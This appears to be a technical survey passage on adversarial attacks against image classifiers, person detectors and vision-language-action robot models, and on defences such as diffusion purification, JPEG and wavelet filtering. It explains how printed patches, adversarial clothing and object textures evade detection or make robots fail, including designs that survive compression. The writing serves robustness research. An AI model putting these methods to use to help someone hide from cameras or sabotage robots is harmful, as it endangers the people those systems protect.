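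The DiffHammer attack looks for the largest group of purifications that share a weakness and gives their gradients more weight. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, it reduced DiffPure's average accuracy to 66.62%, compared with 69.80% for PGD. It came close to its best result in 26 steps, whereas PGD needed 125.

Kang, Song and Li had tried to strengthen the attack by also pushing the intermediate denoised images away from their normal course. Kassis and colleagues report that, once the gradients are correct, both this method and DiffHammer's selection disrupt the optimisation, and plain gradient attacks do better. Accurate gradients seem to matter more than these refinements.

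#### One attempt or ten

A random defence also raises the question of how often the attacker may try. If one purification of an attacked image fails with probability 0.2, ten submissions of the same image succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

A test that purifies each attacked image once would record 80% accuracy, but real attackers can often try more than once. Someone trying to get through a login might have ten attempts before a lockout, and a spammer can try as many times as they like.

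Wang and colleagues therefore report both the average accuracy and the share of images that survive ten purifications. The table gives their results for DiffPure at 4/255, in percent.

| Attack | Average accuracy | Correct all ten times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98 | 76.56 |
| BPDA | 76.27 | 40.82 |
| PGD | 69.80 | 41.02 |
| DiffHammer | 66.62 | 35.16 |

The first row shows that repeated purification lowers accuracy even without an attacker, because the purifier sometimes ruins a clean image. Part of the drop in the last column therefore comes from this unreliability. At 8/255, testing DiffPure with a single purification overstated its robustness to ten submissions by 17.9 points. Kassis and colleagues report robust accuracy of at most 17.19% with corrected gradients and repeated purification.

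The defender can respond by purifying each image several times and taking a majority vote. In the example, the majority of 11 votes is wrong only about 1% of the time, so at least one of ten submissions succeeds about 11% of the time. Voting takes 11 times the computation and fails once the attacker can make most purifications go wrong. Kassis and colleagues found that it helped somewhat against attacks with a fixed norm budget. Voting uses the same idea as randomised smoothing but lacks its guarantee.

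### Whether the low frequencies give the attacker a way through

FreqPure copies the low-frequency amplitudes from the input image, so any changes an attacker has made to them reach the classifier intact. It also keeps the phases within $\delta$ of the input's phases, which the attacker may have altered too. The earlier analysis of filters suggests that an adaptive attacker would put the whole perturbation budget into the low frequencies.

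On CIFAR-10 this channel is narrow, consisting of the coarsest waves. Yin's heat maps showed that a normal classifier is least sensitive to these waves. Even so, in Sharma's experiments, an attack confined to the lowest 4 by 4 DCT coefficients doubled the error rate of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. The danger from coarse perturbations should be greater on ImageNet, where normally trained networks have their smallest margins at low frequencies.

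In Pei's ablation, copying the amplitudes raised accuracy under AutoAttack. This is somewhat reassuring, because an attack that exploited the copied amplitudes should have done better with them than without them. The argument depends on the attack's gradients passing through those amplitudes, and Kassis and colleagues found that earlier attacks on purifiers that refer back to their input lacked this kind of gradient path. Pei and colleagues say that computing gradients accurately and quickly remains difficult, which makes such defences hard to evaluate. Neither they nor Huang and colleagues report the direct test, a PGD attack restricted to the copied frequencies and optimised through the whole method.

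The nearest evidence comes from a low-frequency attack on ordinary diffusion purification, which Kassis and colleagues adapted from a method for removing image watermarks. The attack changes neighbouring pixels together smoothly, and noise dilutes these changes less than large changes to isolated pixels. They report that it reduces robust accuracy to about zero, even when the defender takes a vote. DiffPure copies nothing from its input after the first stage, so coarse changes can survive purification without a protected channel. The attack keeps the picture perceptually similar to the original but has no fixed norm budget, so the result can't be compared directly with the scores at 8/255.

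Some newer purifiers seem to withstand it. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, edit the attacked image in many small steps instead of adding noise once and removing it. At each step they denoise the image from a high noise level, which gives a coarse estimate $u_c$, and from a low one, which gives a detailed estimate $u_f$ that may retain some of the perturbation. The image then moves towards

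$$u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c).$$

When $\gamma$ is above 1, the target exaggerates the detail missing from the coarse estimate. One version also includes a model, trained on attacked images, of what perturbations look like. Under the low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10, that version kept 90.10% accuracy, while a DiffPure variant fell to 0.0%.

The test used 64 images in each of three trials. An attack with no norm budget that fails on nine out of ten images is also one of the warning signs listed earlier. Wesego and Rooshenas stress that differentiating through an optimisation loop is hard, and their own results illustrate how much the gradient calculation matters. Without the perturbation model, TARO scored 88.27% under PGD with a one-step approximation of the gradient, but 71.09% under AutoAttack through the full process. With the model, it scored 86.91% and 87.50% in the same two tests.

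### Comparison with adversarially trained models

MANI-Pure's abstract claims the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench. The claim rests on a comparison with two adversarially trained models from the leaderboard, tested on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. The next table compares the accuracy of these models and the purifiers, in percent.

| Defence | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with generated images (2023) | 92.69 | 71.38 | 70.53 |
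| MeanSparse (2024) | 92.98 | 74.02 | 68.85 |
| FreqPure, WideResNet-70-16 | 92.52 | 62.50 | 78.13 |
| MANI-Pure, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.57 | 61.32 | 78.69 |
| MANI-Pure, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.14 | 91.02 | 92.19 |
| TARO, WideResNet-28-10 | 93.41 | 88.27 | 71.09 |

On the worse result for each defence, adversarially trained models keep 69–71% accuracy and frequency-aware purifiers on ordinary classifiers keep 61–63%. MANI-Pure leads only in the CLIP tests, which used the weak attack. TARO's 71.09% matches adversarial training, but it comes from 128 images and an attack that few others have tried to improve.

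The figures also differ in reliability. An adversarially trained classifier gives the same answer every time, and computing its exact gradient takes little compute, so AutoAttack tests it well. DiffPure's score has fallen repeatedly as attackers improved their gradients. RobustBench's 2021 rules allow only defences with a deterministic output and no inner optimisation loop, which excludes all of these purifiers.

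Purification still has the advantage that it does not require retraining the classifier or depend on one perturbation budget. The two approaches can also share a diffusion model. The 2023 model in the table is robust partly because it was trained on extra images generated by a diffusion model, and it needs no purifier when it classifies an image.

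## Tests on printed patterns, clothing and robot controllers

Most of the attacks so far made small changes throughout a digital image. Someone who wants to hide from a surveillance camera or disrupt a robot usually can't edit the image, but can put a printed pattern in front of the camera. The pattern is visible and covers only part of the scene. If $p$ is the pattern, $T$ places it in the image and the mask $m$ is 1 where it appears, the attacked image is

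$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot T(p).$$

The attacker can use any printable colours inside the mask. A 32 by 32 pixel patch covers about 2% of a 224 by 224 image. If the patch changes each pixel value it covers by half the full range, the perturbation has an l2 norm of about 28. Under an l-infinity limit of 8/255, a perturbation of the whole image can have an l2 norm of at most about 12.

High contrast also weakens defences that rely on rounding. In the earlier example, JPEG at quality 50 erased a checkerboard of 4 grey levels. With a checkerboard of 127 grey levels, the largest coefficient is about 830, and rounding changes it by at most 6%.

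### Distance and viewing angle

A printed pattern has to work after a camera captures it, and distance removes fine detail much as a low-pass filter does. A patch that is 64 pixels wide in the camera's image can show up to 32 cycles across its width, but from four times as far away it is 16 pixels wide and can show only eight. *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (2022) therefore shifted the patch's effect towards low frequencies, which lose less when the image shrinks.

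*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested a patch worn by a person, with 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle. The patch worked best from 1 to 1.5 metres and from directly in front, and less well from 30 degrees to either side. Attackers commonly prepare for such changes with expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises the pattern over random positions, rotations and lighting. EOT can also prepare a pattern for mild blurring or resizing by a defender.

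The amount of fine detail in a patch does not reliably indicate how hard it is to stop. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that natural-looking patches evaded defences better than other patches, although the two differed little in high-frequency content. The paper attributes this evasion to the defences' training data, since many defences learn what a typical patch looks like and natural-looking patches do not match it.

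### A defence that looks for unusual detail

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, used a wavelet transform to find where adversarial patterns lie in an image. Their version takes each 2 by 2 block of grey values, with $a$ and $b$ above $c$ and $d$, and computes three differences:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(b+d-a-c),\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(c+d-a-b),\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(a+d-b-c).$$

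These measure horizontal, vertical and diagonal change. The transform then repeats the calculation on the block averages, so each level measures detail twice as coarse as the one before.

They analysed five square patches and five clothing patterns, all optimised against Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector. Both kinds had much larger wavelet amplitudes than ordinary image patches at the five finest levels. At the sixth and coarsest level, only the clothing patterns had clearly larger amplitudes. The ordinary patches were 16 random crops from photographs of people, so the comparison does not show that adversarial clothes differ from boldly patterned shirts.

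Their defence, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), blurs areas where the wavelet amplitude exceeds a threshold. It does not need to distinguish adversarial patterns from ordinary ones, because if it blurs an ordinary striped shirt by mistake, the detector should still recognise the person from the outline. Unlike JPEG, which treats the whole image in the same way, ASD uses frequency to decide where to blur.

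Location information was essential to the defense. Against the square patch, the defended detector's average precision was 88% with wavelets but about 55% with a Fourier transform or DCT, the same as with no filtering. Average precision combines how many people the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, so higher scores are better for the defender.

ASD also runs the detector on four copies of the image, one unblurred and three blurred using different numbers of wavelet levels, and merges the results. An attacker who wants to hide someone must succeed on all four copies. This helps against the attacks in these tests, but it could make it easier to trick the detector into reporting a person who isn't there, since a false detection in one copy might be enough.

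### Scores against unaware and adaptive attackers

Against a square patch made by an attacker unaware of the defence, ASD scored 83.75% on its own and 93.21% when combined with a detector adversarially trained on small pixel changes.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues tested three adaptive attacks. The first optimised the patch through the whole defended system, the second added a penalty for large wavelet amplitudes, and the third limited the patch's contrast so that it never crossed the threshold. Limiting the contrast worked best against ASD alone and lowered its score to 58.78%. The penalty worked best against ASD combined with adversarial training, but the score was still 88.00%.

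The next table gives average precision in percent for Faster R-CNN against adaptive attackers. AdvPatch is a square patch and AdvTshirt is a larger patch on a shirt. AdvTexture covers clothes with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT covers them with camouflage. All the attacks were digital, with patches pasted onto photographs and clothing rendered on computer models of people.

| Defence | No attack | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
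|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.21 | 36.99 | 8.93 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| ASD | 96.34 | 58.78 | 60.16 | 15.86 | 4.71 |
| Adversarial training | 95.96 | 55.46 | 9.59 | 29.08 | 39.59 |
| JPEG-based filter and adversarial training | 89.92 | 52.59 | 8.04 | 25.98 | 39.17 |
| ASD and adversarial training | 96.12 | 88.00 | 62.04 | 70.08 | 54.64 |

Adding the JPEG-based filter to adversarial training made the results slightly worse in every column. ASD and adversarial training did much better together than either did alone, especially against clothing. A low-contrast pattern can get past ASD, but to fool the adversarially trained detector, the attacker needs a stronger pattern, which ASD can find more easily.

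The paper presents this division of labour as complete, but its proof does not support that. The proof shows that small changes in pixel values always have small wavelet amplitudes, but the paper concludes the reverse, that small wavelet amplitudes always mean small changes in pixel values. A smooth ramp from black to white across 64 pixels is a counterexample, because it stays under ASD's threshold at all three levels yet covers the full range of brightness. ASD also converts the image to grey before checking for patterns, so it misses any pattern whose colours have the same grey value. The adaptive attacks could in principle have found such patterns, and the scores suggest that these patterns are not easy to exploit in a small patch.

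The advantage was smaller on another detector, YOLOv8. ASD averaged 57.81%, which was 4.67 points more than the 53.14% for adversarial training combined with an older method that smooths sharp local changes. The paper reports a lead of 10.15 points over earlier defences, but that figure compares ASD with adversarial training alone.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues also tested the defence on videos of people wearing real adversarial clothes. The clothes had been made to fool an undefended detector, so this tested an attacker unaware of the defence. On 192 frames for each of the two types of clothing, ASD combined with adversarial training scored 100% on both. Adversarial training alone scored 99% and 100%, so ASD could add almost nothing. ASD alone scored 86% on the repeating pattern but only 19% on the camouflage, whose limited colours keep its wavelet amplitudes low.

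### One set of clothes against nine defences

Six months before ASD appeared, an overlapping group of researchers showed that existing defences cope badly with adversarial clothing. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) first tested how patch size affects a defence that limits unusually strong activations inside the detector. Against an adaptive patch of the usual size, the defence kept average precision above 53%, compared with 37% without it. The benefit disappeared when the patch was 1.5 times as wide.

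Clothes can cover a larger area than a board that size, which would look odd in a person's hands. The researchers optimised a pattern on a computer model of a person, rendered from many angles against varied backgrounds. They designed it to attack three versions of Faster R-CNN together: the undefended detector, the one that limits activations, and an adversarially trained one. They then printed the pattern on cloth and had the cloth made into a shirt and trousers.

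In the physical tests, two people turned in circles in front of a camera. An attack succeeded on a frame if the detector did not draw a sufficiently accurate box around a person with at least 50% confidence. The table compares clothes designed to fool the undefended detector with the set designed to fool all three versions. The last column gives average precision in digital tests of the pattern designed to fool all three. All figures are percentages.

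| Defence | Physical success, undefended target | Physical success, three targets | Digital average precision, three targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09 | 96.09 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial training | 5.47 | 64.84 | 11.08 |
| Limits on activations (FNC) | 95.31 | 98.44 | 3.71 |
| Smoothing of sharp changes (LGS) | 28.12 | 82.81 | 1.19 |
| Filtering by local information (IDBD) | 25.00 | 69.53 | 0.76 |
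| Patch segmentation and removal (SAC) | 96.09 | 96.09 | 0.60 |
| Limits on activations in suspect areas (APE) | 92.19 | 94.53 | 0.36 |
| Protective frame around the image (UDF) | 72.66 | 81.25 | 1.65 |
| Replacement of complex areas (Jedi) | 78.91 | 87.50 | 17.24 |
| Patch detection (NAPGuard) | 96.09 | 96.09 | 0.60 |

A random clothing pattern hardly affected the undefended detector, which scored 88.52% in the digital test. The adversarial pattern reduced every defended detector to 17.24% or less. The attackers had planned for only two of the nine defences, but the other seven failed too. In physical tests, the attack had the same success rates against the two methods that search for patches as against no defence, probably because these methods had learned to find a compact patch and the clothes don't contain one.

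The clothes worked less well from the side, where the camera sees less of the pattern. From directly in front, they succeeded at least 80% of the time against every defence. Their success rate also varied with distance, but stayed above 20% against every defence at all distances tested.

ASD was not tested against this pattern in the published comparison. The tests used a repeating pattern and a camouflage pattern because, according to the ASD paper, no texture attack without constraints exists. However, the 2025 study had already removed both constraints. An adaptive version of its pattern reduced an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN to 5.97%, compared with 29.08% and 39.59% for the attacks in the ASD tests. ASD's scores against clothing may therefore be too favourable.

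### Patches that disrupt robots

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. An error in one movement changes what the robot's camera captures next, so a pattern that stays in view can disrupt a whole task. Researchers usually test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. One of its four task groups, Long, requires longer sequences of actions.

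Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, attacked π0, a model that starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement in ten steps. They put a 32-by-32-pixel patch over the gripper in the view from the robot's wrist camera and optimised it to disturb the first refinement step. In simulation, the robot then failed 99.8% of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. A random patch of the same size caused 3.7% to fail. In the five episodes they examined closely, the attacked robot closed its gripper almost at once, before reaching anything.

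When the attacker ignored JPEG compression, the patch usually still worked at quality 75 or above, but its success rate fell to about 2% at quality 50. When the attacker optimised the patch through JPEG at quality 50, the success rate recovered to 28.7%. Without the patch, the robot completed 71–100% of tasks across the range of compression, so JPEG wasn't simply breaking the controller.

The 2% figure can't be an average over all four groups of tasks, because the attack's success rate on the Long tasks levelled off at 16–21% even under the heaviest compression. Some of these remaining failures may come from the patch covering the view, since a random patch caused 8.8% of the Long tasks to fail.

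JPEG did not stop every patch. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested another patch with JPEG at quality 60, with Gaussian blur and with no defence. The patch's success rates ranged from about 69% to 91% across these tests. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) says JPEG and blur give limited protection in such tests, and instead changes the robot model's internal representations while the model runs.

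### Textures and generated images that survive compression

*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) changed the surface colours of an object that the robot had to handle. In simulation, this raised the average failure rate of OpenVLA, an open robot model, from 24.1% to 88.1%, while random noise on the object raised it only to 31.1%. With JPEG compression, added noise, a median filter or reduced bit depth as a defence, the failure rate was still 86.6–87.3%. These rates include tasks that OpenVLA fails even without an attack. Excluding those tasks, as DRIFT's measure does, would lower the undefended rate from 88.1% to about 84%.

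Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, searched inside a diffusion model for patches that would look like ordinary pictures. Their attack, DURA, can steer the robot towards a chosen action, such as staying still. With JPEG compression at quality 10, simulated robots still failed 90% of tasks with OpenVLA and 100% with another model, π0-FAST. Noise and reduced bit depth left the failure rates at 98–100%. An ordinary picture in the same place also raised OpenVLA's failure rate, from 23.5% to 39.5%, so the optimisation did not cause all of the failures.

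The difference from DRIFT probably comes from how each method builds its pattern. DRIFT optimises the pixels of its patch separately and does not reward smoothness. Suppose such a patch resembles random noise with a typical variation of 60 grey levels. Its energy would spread over all 64 coefficients in each JPEG block, each with a typical size of 60. At quality 50, many of the finer patterns have a rounding step of around 100, so rounding would erase about 60% of their coefficients. The high-contrast checkerboard survived because its energy was concentrated in far fewer coefficients. JPEG's loss of fine colour detail probably weakens the patch too, since DRIFT's colour patches needed only about half the perturbation budget of its grey ones.

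Tex3D sets colours only at the corners of the triangles that make up the object's surface and blends them in between, so the pattern changes gradually. JPEG preserves gradual changes well. Even at quality 10, its standard brightness table rounds a block's average brightness to the nearest 10 grey levels, a small error compared with the 64-level maximum change that Tex3D tested. A median filter also leaves smooth areas almost unchanged. DURA's patches come from a model that generates natural-looking images, and Han and colleagues found that neighbouring pixels vary less in them than in patches optimised directly in pixels.

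DRIFT may also be easier to disrupt because it works only above a minimum strength. When Tae and Lee limited how far the patch's colours could change from their starting values, the attack's success rate was at most 8.2% with a limit of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 97% with a limit of 0.1. JPEG might therefore stop the attack by weakening the pattern below such a threshold, without erasing it.

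These comparisons do not isolate the effect of smoothness, because the attacks targeted different models and covered different amounts of the image. OpenVLA was also less reliable than π0 even without an attack. Tex3D can include random blur during optimisation, which would help it withstand some of the defences. A fairer test would use smooth and non-smooth patches of the same size against the same robot model, and compress both.

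### One texture for many tasks

*UniTexture* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) optimised one texture for a plate or bowl and used it on ten tasks. In simulation, average task success fell from 90.0% to 48.4% across two robot models and two groups of tasks. Textures made for one model, π0.5, also lowered the success rate of another, OpenVLA, to 26–61%. With textures made for OpenVLA, π0.5 still completed 92–97% of tasks.

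Some of the attack's effect came from OpenVLA's sensitivity to unfamiliar surfaces. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA succeeded 77% of the time with the bowl's original texture shown in the same rendering system, 53% with random noise, and 25% with the adversarial texture. The attack was meant to push the robot's arm upwards, but in this case the arm moved slightly downwards on average. Dai and colleagues did not test input transformations, so the results do not show whether compression would help.

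### Evidence from physical robots

The compression results for DRIFT, Tex3D and DURA all come from simulation. Tae and Lee describe their patch as a sticker 2–3 cm wide, but tested it only as pixels pasted at a fixed place in the simulated camera's view. A real sticker would also have to withstand printing, changes in lighting and errors in placement.

Chen, Huang and colleagues tested Tex3D physically by printing objects with its adversarial colours and having a Franka robot arm handle them, with 100 trials per task. When they varied the object's position, the arm failed 66.8–67.6% of the time, compared with 40.8–50.8% for a flat patch. A flat patch designed to withstand physical changes raised the failure rate to 49.8–56.6%. In simulation, changing the camera angle lowered the robot's failure rate from 100% to 67.4% with the flat patch, while the rate with Tex3D stayed above 80%.

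Han and colleagues put a printed DURA patch in front of a Franka arm that was moving bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch appeared, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This demonstration shows that the effect can carry over to a real robot, but it does not give a success rate. The results labelled "physical" in the paper's main table also come from simulated tasks, using patches optimised on a model trained with real robot data.
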